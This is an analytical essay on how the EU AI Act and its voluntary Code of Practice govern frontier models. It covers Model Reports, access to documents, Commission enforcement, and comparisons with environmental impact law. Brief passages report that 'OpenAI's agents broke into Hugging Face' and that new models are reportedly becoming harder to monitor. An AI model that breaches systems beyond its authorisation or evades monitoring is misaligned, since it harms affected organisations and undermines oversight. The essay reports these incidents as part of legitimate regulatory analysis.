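OpenAI (2026) published a document on 28 May that it describes as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records its assessment of each model in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a launch. This practice predates the Code, and OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* notes that the company had published system cards with major releases for years. Anthropic also publishes system cards and risk reports. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with evaluation results and mitigation plans, and summarises them in model cards.

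OpenAI's public Framework describes a process and not a particular model, so a reader who compares it with the contents of a Model Report finds large gaps that only a system card could fill:

| Contents of the Model Report | Minimum in a public summary | OpenAI's public Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1: the model and its intended behaviour | Nothing specific | Nothing on individual models; a separate public document, the Model Spec, covers intended behaviour |
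| 7.2: reasons for proceeding, and when they would fail | Nothing specific | A statement that OpenAI records both, without the reasons for any model |
| 7.3: risk assessment, test results and safeguards | High-level results and safeguards | General methods and safeguards; tiers for three of the four specified risks |
| 7.4: outside evaluators' reports | Nothing specific | A statement that OpenAI may seek outside input |
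| 7.5: changes to the wider risk landscape | Nothing specific | No equivalent |

Outsiders can still use the document to check OpenAI against the Code. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four specified risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. The document also doesn't estimate when a model will reach the next tier, although the Code requires this estimate in the full Framework. OpenAI would skip a six-monthly update if a model's capabilities had not "materially" changed, whereas the Code allows this only if they have not changed. The version held by the AI Office may be more complete, but readers of the public version can tell which points to ask about.

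Other organisations have done similar checks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had published about their tests with the Code's rules on bringing out a model's full capabilities. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The accusation concerns California law, but the group could make it only because OpenAI's promise was public.

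Some voluntary reports go beyond the Code's minimum. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains that it based its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It warns that the resulting estimates are highly uncertain because historical data is scarce. This warning helps readers decide how much weight to give the estimates, but a high-level summary could easily omit it.

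A firm legal duty to publish would not guarantee a useful document either. Providers must use the AI Office's template for their public summaries of training content, but AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* evaluated 80 of these summaries and found problems with accessibility, vagueness and missing information.

### Taking part without a right to be heard

The Code does mention ways for outsiders to contribute to an assessment:

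- interviews, surveys and community consultations about a model's effects, including its effects on vulnerable groups
- frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders after release
- feedback from users
- tests that a wider community designs, with public leaderboards
- research with universities, civil society and independent researchers

These methods are examples, so a company can choose among them or use others. It decides whom to ask and does not have to show them its findings. For example, a company could survey nurses about computer failures without mentioning that it was about to release a model that could cause such failures. It would not have to publish the nurses' answers or explain why it disregarded them, whereas the ski-lift authority must account for the hunter's comment.

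Companies that have signed the Code meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply it. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the Safety and Security chapter (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). The Code gives patients, hospital staff and other affected groups no comparable forum. Google's own framework provides for engaging external parties "as needed", but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, points out that the framework does not specify when, in what role or with what information.

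### Asking the Commission for a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those received from companies. A citizen or resident could therefore ask the Commission for a Model Report without giving a reason.

Suppose the hospital association applies on 2 September, the day after the model's release. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, until 23 September, and can extend this by another 15, until 14 October. Even if the Commission then agrees to disclose something, the model may already have been on sale for six weeks.

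The first legal question could be whether the Commission holds the report. The regulation covers documents in an institution's possession, while the Code requires a Signatory only to provide "access", for example through a secure channel. If officials read the report on the company's server and keep no copy, the Commission could argue that it holds no document to release. The association could reply that the Commission's choice of software should not let it avoid the regulation.

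If the Commission has a copy, it would probably consult the company, which can object to disclosure but not veto it. The Commission can then refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, commercial interests, or the purpose of inspections and investigations. Under the regulation, an overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat a refusal based on commercial interests or investigations, but not one based on public security.

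The Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, such as the files in merger and state aid cases. The Commission would have a good argument for the same presumption if it were investigating the model, but a weaker one if it had simply received the report. In *PTC Therapeutics* (C-175/18 P, 2020), the Court upheld the EU medicines regulator's decision to release a clinical study report, with limited redactions, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm its interests. A clinical study report is evidence that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a Model Report does much the same for an AI model. However, a Model Report could contain information that helps attackers, which a clinical study report rarely does.

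The association is therefore very unlikely to get the complete report. It has a better chance of partial access, perhaps to the list of risks the company considered, its general conclusions and the dates of its updates. Article 78 would support many redactions, but it does not remove the right to request access.

### Whether energy use counts as environmental information

A request for a model's energy use might do better. For the company's training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the earlier assumptions about H100 chips imply about 6.7 million chip-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling:

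energy = 6.7 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 9.4 million kWh

That is roughly what 2,500 homes use in a year, at 3,700 kWh each.

Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention to EU institutions, lists energy among the factors that count as environmental information if they are likely to affect air, water or land. Electricity use on this scale probably qualifies. The regulation also stops the Commission from citing commercial interests to withhold information that "relates to emissions into the environment".

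Energy use might not pass that second test. In a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate (C-673/13 P, 2016), the Court of Justice held that "emissions" are not limited to those from industrial plants, but that even a direct link to emissions is not enough for information to qualify. A power station emits the carbon dioxide, so the electricity figure is linked to emissions but does not describe them. An estimate of the training run's carbon emissions would be more likely to qualify.

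The Code does not list energy use among the contents of a Model Report. The AI Act puts it in the technical documentation that providers prepare under Article 53 and give the AI Office on request. If the Office has never asked for the figure, it has nothing to disclose. A successful request would release only that figure, since a model's cyber tests do not count as environmental information just because the model uses energy. If a Signatory had examined damage to the environment as a systemic risk, that part of its report might also qualify.

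Someone living near a data centre may find it easier to get information about energy use. If the centre needs an environmental impact assessment, the report should describe its energy demand, though not the share used for any one model.

### What has to stay secret

Publishing a full Model Report could help the attackers it describes. The report contains random samples from each relevant test, so one on the hospital model might include working attack code. Even a single figure, such as the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, can help criminals. But criminals can find that figure by making attempts themselves, while a hospital deciding how much to spend on security would need it to be published.

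The report also describes how the company protects its model against theft. For this part, it can publish the standard it meets and withhold the details. Google's framework, for instance, builds on a security level published by the research organisation RAND and adds measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive access.

Competitors would be very interested in new training methods and in the company's plans for the next six months. Publishing a more efficient training method could also speed up other developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Companies disagree about what other information has to be secret. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* says Anthropic disclosed the broad sources of its training data, such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who opted in. Mistral does not discuss its training datasets, according to Stanford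 CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. Nobody could rebuild Anthropic's dataset from its list of sources, so a company can evidently tell the public something about a secret without revealing the secret itself.

Another argument for confidentiality is that staff will write less candidly if they expect journalists to read their doubts. This is a good reason to have a confidential version, but it also makes it more important to check the public version, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

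The EIA Directive's non-technical summary offers a way to divide the material. For the hospital model, a company might divide it like this:

| Public summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|
| Expected extra damage of €6 million a year, against a limit of €20 million | The attack, step by step |
| The assumption that safeguards stop 80% of attempts | The prompts that got past them |
| The case for release fails if they stop fewer than half | How the company would detect this |
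| Whether independent evaluators tested the model | Their test tasks and the model's answers |

Anthropic argues that transparency standards should be flexible and lightweight so that they can change as better practices emerge. Flexibility makes sense for test methods, which may be out of date within months. The four items in the left-hand column are less likely to become outdated, and the vague training summaries suggest that companies will disclose little if they have too much freedom over what to include.

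The Digital Services Act shows how to enforce such a division. The largest platforms must publish reports on their risk assessments and compliance audits. They can remove confidential or dangerous details, but must send regulators the complete versions with their reasons for each removal. A similar rule for Model Reports would narrow the question from whether a summary is "necessary" to whether a particular redaction is.

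The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain platform data to study systemic risks. The AI Office could similarly let a few independent experts read the full Model Report under a duty of confidentiality and publish an opinion on whether its public summary is fair. The public would still have to trust the experts, who could not reveal the evidence behind a critical opinion.

Neither arrangement would let the public comment before release. A 30-day consultation on every model would delay launches and reveal unannounced products. Consultation on the Framework would avoid both problems, because the Framework covers all of a company's models and the company must reassess it at least every 12 months. Most people cannot judge the design of a cyber test, but they are as entitled as the company's engineers to an opinion on whether €20 million of extra damage to hospitals each year is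 acceptable. The public list that Martino Lena proposes would show them where companies make such choices. The company could answer their comments in the changelog it must already write for each Framework update, and publish that part.

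## Enforcement and judicial review

The EIA Directive relies heavily on lawsuits by local people, who can go to court if, for example, an authority approves a ski lift and ignores a hunter's report of a breeding place. Under the AI Act, enforcement of the duties for models with systemic risk depends on the Commission, and people whom a model might harm have very few ways to bring a case themselves.

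### Challenging an environmental consent

Article 11 of the directive requires Member States to let the public concerned challenge the "substantive or procedural legality" of a decision before a court or another independent body. An environmental group could argue that the authority allowed only 20 days for comments (procedure), or that its conclusion about the grouse contradicts the evidence in the EIA report (substance). The court does not decide whether the village needs a ski lift. Proceedings must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive".

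States may require individuals to show either a sufficient interest in the case or the impairment of a right. Recognised environmental organisations meet both tests automatically, and the Court of Justice has stopped states from undermining this. In *Djurgården* (C-263/08, 2009), it rejected a Swedish rule that only organisations with at least 2,000 members could appeal. In *Trianel* (C-115/09, 2011), a dispute over a German coal plant, it held that environmental groups can rely not only on rules that protect individuals but also on rules that protect nature, which hardly anyone could otherwise enforce in court.

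Four other rulings determine what a lawsuit can achieve.

Delena Wells lived beside a long-dormant English quarry. The authorities set new conditions for reopening it without first carrying out an environmental assessment. In *Wells* (C-201/02, 2004), the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive against the state, even though this would hurt the quarry's owners. The authorities also had to undo the effects of the missing assessment, for example by revoking or suspending the consent so that they could carry one out. If Wells agreed, the state could compensate her instead. Developers therefore risk losing a consent granted without a required assessment.

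German law let courts annul a consent if there had been no assessment, but not if the assessment was defective. In *Altrip* (C-72/12, 2013), a case about a flood-retention scheme on the Rhine, the Court of Justice held that this was too narrow. A national court can disregard a procedural defect only if it is satisfied that the decision would have been the same without it, and it cannot make the challenger prove that the decision would have been different. It must also consider how serious the defect was, including whether it deprived the public of information or a chance to participate. For example, a court would probably uphold consent for a ski lift if the authority had misprinted its postal address but everyone had commented online. It would be much more likely to annul the consent if the authority had withheld a survey of the local grouse.

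Germany also barred challengers from raising objections in court that they had not raised during the consultation. In *Commission v Germany* (C-137/14, 2015), the Court rejected this restriction. For example, a group that had written only about grouse during the consultation could add an argument about landslides in court. The Court accepted that states may exclude arguments that someone holds back abusively or in bad faith.

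**Compensation.** Jutta Leth owned a house near Vienna airport, which the authorities had allowed to expand without an environmental assessment. She claimed €120,000 for the house's loss of value. In *Leth* (C-420/11, 2013), the Court held that the directive can protect people from financial loss when the loss is a direct economic consequence of a project's environmental effects. But a missing assessment does not in itself entitle them to compensation. They must show, among other things, that the failure to assess directly caused the loss. This is difficult because an authority could have assessed the noise fully and still approved the expansion.

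### The Derrybrien wind farm

The best-known enforcement case under the directive began with a 70-turbine wind farm on a peat-covered hill at Derrybrien, in western Ireland. Between 1998 and 2003, the authorities granted the wind farm's consents without the assessment the directive requires. During construction in October 2003, a large mass of peat slid down the hill and polluted a river, killing about 50,000 fish.

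The Commission, which can sue Member States that break EU law, took Ireland to the Court of Justice and won in 2008 (C-215/06). Ireland created a procedure for assessing such projects retrospectively, but years passed without an assessment of the wind farm. The Commission sued again. Ireland replied that the consents had become final because the time limit for challenging them had expired, and that it could not force the operator to apply for a new consent.

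The Court rejected these arguments in 2019 (C-261/18). An expired time limit protects a consent from direct legal challenge, but it does not release the state from its duty to remedy the missing assessment. The operator was also a subsidiary of a state-controlled electricity company. The Court ordered Ireland to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 a day (about €5.5 million a year) until it complied.

In February 2022, the Irish planning board refused the retrospective consent, and the electricity company then decided to close the wind farm. If the daily penalty ran until that refusal, it came to about €12.2 million on top of the €5 million.

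The state paid these penalties because the directive binds states, which must make their authorities and developers comply. Taxpayers therefore paid for a mistake by public authorities. The operator paid no fine, although it lost its wind farm. The case also shows that environmental enforcement does not depend only on lawsuits by neighbours. The Commission could still act after the consents had become final, though more than 18 years passed between the landslide and the refusal.

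### The Commission's powers over AI providers

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's powers form a series of steps. Suppose the AI Office suspects that the safeguards on the hospital model are much weaker than the company claimed.

| Article | Power | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The company must send its records of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
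| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts | Experts try to defeat the safeguards themselves |
| 93 | Require measures | The company must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The company pays if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Before the Commission requires measures, the Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider promises, for example, to repair its safeguards within a month, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Article 94 entitles the provider to be heard before the Commission requires a measure, except in urgent cases.

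In the 2024 text, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". A company with a badly argued Model Report could therefore argue that the Commission may fine it for the breach but has no express power to order a better report. The separate power to restrict or withdraw a model is worded more broadly, but using it because of an inadequate report would be drastic.

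The fine has two possible ceilings, and the higher one applies: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million. If the company had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two ceilings, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is more than 3% of the company's turnover. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission also takes account of commitments under the Code.

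For any company with annual revenue above €500 million, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue. A company might expect to gain more than that by launching a month before its competitors, so losing access to the EU market is probably the greater threat.

A company can also be fined without having broken its Article 55 duties. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, and refusing the Commission access to a model. These grounds matter because the regime relies on companies' own reports. If a company overstates its safeguards, for example by claiming that they stop 80% of attacks, repeating the claim in an official answer increases its risk of a fine.

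### Rules for investigations

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission must use some of these powers. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator has no look-back period.

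Article 5(3) is the most far-reaching provision. It allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement, and the measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market".

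This strengthens the case that the Commission can act before a release. If the AI Office learned in August that the hospital model had almost no working safeguards, the Commission could try to stop the 1 September launch. But the provider would have a serious argument for asking the EU courts to disregard Article 5(3). The regulation is based on two provisions of the AI Act that authorise detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, and a regulation of this kind cannot create powers that the Act does not give.

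Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the evidence in the file, though usually only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted documents.

### The record since August 2026

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August. It launched a public complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on others' models. It also filled the vacant post of lead scientific adviser. Mätzler describes these changes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

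The questions covered several matters that the public cannot check. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine.

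On 11 September, after the news about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

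The first round of requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

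In November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these requests and an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter urged the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their models.

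In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So after four months of enforcement, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or fines under these rules.

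A formal case would test the Act's research exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 would then apply well before release, and a company facing a large fine would almost certainly contest that interpretation in court.

### Who can go to court about a model

A company can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. A company can also challenge a Commission order to withdraw a model, but the courts then review only whether the order was lawful.

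The hospital association is in a much weaker position. Even if it believes that the company's Model Report badly underestimates the danger, there is no public consent for it to challenge. It can complain to the AI Office, whose complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the AI Act does not entitle the association to an investigation or a reasoned reply.

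Downstream providers have a slightly stronger position. Article 89 gives them a specific right to complain about a model provider. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing the proceedings. The implementing regulation gives no such right to a hospital, a patient or an environmental group.

If the Commission investigates and clears the company, the association could try to challenge that decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Because the decision is addressed to someone else, the association would have to show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to it. In *Plaumann* (25/62, 1963), the Court of Justice held that a decision individually concerns challengers only if it affects them because of characteristics or circumstances that distinguish them from everyone else,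 much as if it had been addressed to them. The same model could harm thousands of European hospitals, so no single hospital would be likely to pass this test. This result is perverse for systemic risk, because no one can show individual concern about a danger that threatens everyone.

In *Greenpeace* (C-321/95 P, 1998), residents of the Canary Islands and environmental groups challenged the Commission's funding of two power stations, which they said lacked a proper environmental assessment. The Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because the funding did not individually concern them. It added that they could enforce their rights under the EIA Directive in Spanish courts, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice. That alternative is largely missing for AI models because no national authority approves their release.

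An action against the Commission for failing to act would face similar problems. The association would have to show that the Commission was legally required to adopt a decision that would directly and individually concern it, but the AI Act mostly gives the Commission powers that it "may" use.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive offers a partial way around these obstacles. It lets approved consumer organisations enforce a list of laws that now includes the AI Act. Such an organisation could ask a national court for an injunction against a provider whose infringement harms consumers' collective interests. The provider could reply that only the Commission can enforce Article 55, and courts have not yet settled that question. The organisation would also have to prove its case without the Model Report unless the court ordered the provider to disclose it. This route might work for a chatbot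 that harms its users, but it is poorly suited to an attack on a hospital's computers.

### Lawsuits or a single regulator

Environmental lawsuits can be slow and expensive. If a court suspends the ski lift for 18 months over the missing breeding place, the village may lose two winter seasons, even if the authority later approves the same lift. Opponents can also sue mainly to make a project too expensive, although the *Altrip* ruling lets courts disregard defects that did not affect the decision.

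The benefit is that many people can look for mistakes and act on them without the regulator's permission. The authority that approved the ski lift has little reason to reopen its decision, whereas the hunter knows about the seventh breeding place and the environmental group can pay a lawyer. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives the authority a reason to do the work properly from the start. But the system depends on someone noticing the defect, being able to afford the case and meeting the deadline. A project on a remote peat bog with few neighbours may go unchallenged until the peat has started to slide.

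A specialised regulator has advantages over most courts in overseeing AI. It can read confidential evidence, test a model with its safeguards removed and decide for the whole EU at once. If 27 national courts had to judge whether the same model was too dangerous, they could reach conflicting conclusions long after a newer model had replaced it.

The AI Office sent its first requests only 22 days after it gained its powers, but the next steps have been slower. Bloomberg reported on the planned investigations almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is still fast compared with Derrybrien, but an AI company can release several models in five months.

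The greater weakness is that outsiders can hardly challenge the Commission when it decides not to act. It might have good reasons, such as weak evidence or a more urgent case. It might also lack staff or worry about foreign policy, since it is trying to persuade the United States to join a global agreement on AI. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, has complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, and has urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

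The scientific panel puts some outside pressure on the Commission, because a simple majority of its members can send the Commission an alert about a dangerous model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But the Commission decides whether to act on the alert.

Under EU competition law, a company or person with a legitimate interest can complain to the Commission about a cartel. If the Commission rejects the complaint, it must give reasons, which the complainant can challenge in court. The judges check whether the Commission examined the evidence properly, without running the investigation themselves. As a compromise, the EU could give the same right to qualified organisations, such as a hospital association, that complain about a model with systemic risk. A complaint alone would not delay a launch, but the Commission would have to explain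 why it had left the model on the market.

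## A voluntary code and a binding directive as legal forms

If a hospital association complained that a company had sent its Model Report three weeks late, the Commission would first have to decide whether the company had broken any law. The AI Act does not mention Model Reports. They exist only in the Code, which companies do not have to sign.

| Layer | Whom it binds | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
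| Article 55 of the AI Act | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it |
| The Code | Companies that choose to sign | Methods, documents and deadlines for meeting those duties |
| The Model Report | Signatories, through the Code | The evidence and the case for releasing one model |

A Signatory that submits its Model Report late has broken a commitment under the Code but has not necessarily breached Article 55, because it may have assessed the model thoroughly and only been slow to send the result. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and serves as guidance on existing ones.

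### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, and only for the duties that a standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code does not give a company the presumption, although this is a common misconception.

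The difference affects who bears the burden of proof. If a harmonised standard required a company to test its safeguards against 1,000 jailbreaks, and the company did so, the Commission would have to presume compliance with that part of Article 55 unless it could show otherwise. If the same test appeared only in the Code, the company could offer its results as evidence, but the Commission could find them insufficient. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already stated that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

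In practice, signing the Code offers more protection than the law guarantees. According to Paul, Weiss, the AI Office has stated that it will treat Signatories that comply with the Code as complying with the Act. It also promised leniency in the first year to Signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments. If the Office changed its position, a company could argue that it had relied on these assurances. EU courts protect such expectations, but not where the assurance conflicts with the law.

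A harmonised standard would give providers more legal certainty than the Code. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, but none yet exists for Article 55. Their work on the AI Act has concentrated on high-risk systems, and delays in that work were a main reason the EU postponed the rules for those systems. The drafters described the Code as a bridge to future standards, and on a literal reading of Article 55(2), providers lose the right to rely on it once a standard is published.

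The change might not make the rules stricter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents. Companies could therefore considerably influence the text with the stronger legal effect.

### How the drafters wrote the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the work. For this Code, it selected 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the three working groups behind the Safety and Security chapter.

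In March 2025, the European Commission counted about 1,000 people and organisations that had taken part in the working groups and workshops. Participants sent 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. Three drafts preceded the final text, and Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives their dates.

| Version | Date | Provisions for models with systemic risk | Performance indicators |
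|---|---|---:|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 17 measures | Planned |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 commitments | Included, as provisional examples |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 commitments | Dropped |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | 10 commitments | None |

The numbers fell partly because the drafters merged some provisions, so the Code did not necessarily become weaker. Dropping the key performance indicators was a more substantial change, because they would have given the AI Office a measurable sign of whether a company was keeping a commitment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* illustrated the idea with a rule under which a company whose model has capability X adopts safeguards Y and tracks them with indicators Z. For the hospital model, Z might have been the share of expert attacks that the safeguards stop each month.

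Article 56 requires performance indicators only "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with more precise reporting commitments. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* found that the drafters had moved parts of the copyright indicators into the measures themselves. The final safety chapter contains some firm numbers, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, but companies now choose most of their own measures of success, which makes it harder for the AI Office to compare companies. Paul, Weiss found that the final chapter was much shorter than earlier versions and relied more on general principles.

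The drafters worked quickly. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second appeared three weeks later. Even so, the final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, which left companies 23 days before Article 55 began to apply.

### Approval without binding force

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The July 2026 amendment reduced the Board's role in future assessments. Previously, the AI Office and the Board had to assess a code together, but now the Commission assesses it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

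The original Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, a phrase the Act did not define. The phrase could have meant that the Code's measures would bind companies that had not signed, or only that approval confirmed the Code as valid evidence of compliance throughout the EU. The July 2026 amendment deleted this power, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows, so the question no longer matters for this Code.

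Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Since the Code has passed its assessment, the Commission would probably need a new, negative finding to use this power.

### Who has signed and who has not

As of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as smaller European firms such as Almawave and Pleias. The total is a poor measure of the safety chapter's coverage, because many of these companies may have no model with systemic risk.

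Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the code. In *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Gustavo Gil Gasiola had questioned whether the Commission would accept partial signatures. Article 56(7) of the AI Act expressly allows partial commitment only for providers whose models present no systemic risk, who may leave out the safety chapter. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

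Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with the Code's. If the company in the hospital example had not signed, it could organise its evidence differently and leave out the five random samples from each test. It would still have to show that it had evaluated the model properly, assessed the risk to hospitals and reduced it. The guidelines also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less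 about how they work.

This makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin's *GPAI Code of Practice* lists fewer audits and easier information requests among the potential benefits of signing. A company has to weigh these against the risk of publicly promising more than the Act requires.

### How guidance hardens the Code

The Code's general wording leaves room for interpretation, and later guidance can turn it into more specific expectations. In October 2026, the Commission published a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, under which a Signatory must allocate four responsibilities:

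- overseeing how the company manages the risk
- owning the risk, which means managing it directly
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving assurance that the process is adequate

The study interprets this voluntary text with the methods lawyers use for binding EU law. These methods are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. The study also applies the principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

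Suppose the company makes one manager responsible for both reducing the hospital model's cyber risk and assuring the board that this work is adequate. The company might claim to have met the letter of the measure, since someone holds each responsibility. Interpreted by its purpose, the measure would probably require a different person to give the assurance, because managers are poor judges of their own work.

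The checklist is not binding by itself. But Signatories have agreed to read the Code together with the AI Office's guidance, and the Office could adopt the checklist as guidance, raise it in the Signatory Taskforce or ask companies the same questions. Mätzler thinks the Office's first formal requests for information will also clarify expectations. A company can dispute each new interpretation, but this gets harder once its competitors have accepted it.

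### What a directive does differently

A directive binds Member States to achieve a result but lets them choose the form and methods. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies. Article 55 is stronger than the EIA Directive in this respect. It applied to providers throughout the EU on the same day, whereas the directive imposes duties on a private ski-lift developer only through national law.

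All 27 Member States have to write the directive into their own laws, a step called transposition. This can take years. The deadline for the original directive was July 1988, but Germany did not pass its environmental assessment act until 1990. The national laws also differ, for example on who may write the report and whether a scoping opinion is compulsory, so identical projects in two countries can go through different procedures.

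Reform is slow for the same reason. The Commission proposed the last major changes to the EIA Directive in October 2012. The EU adopted them in April 2014, and member states had until May 2017 to write them into national law.

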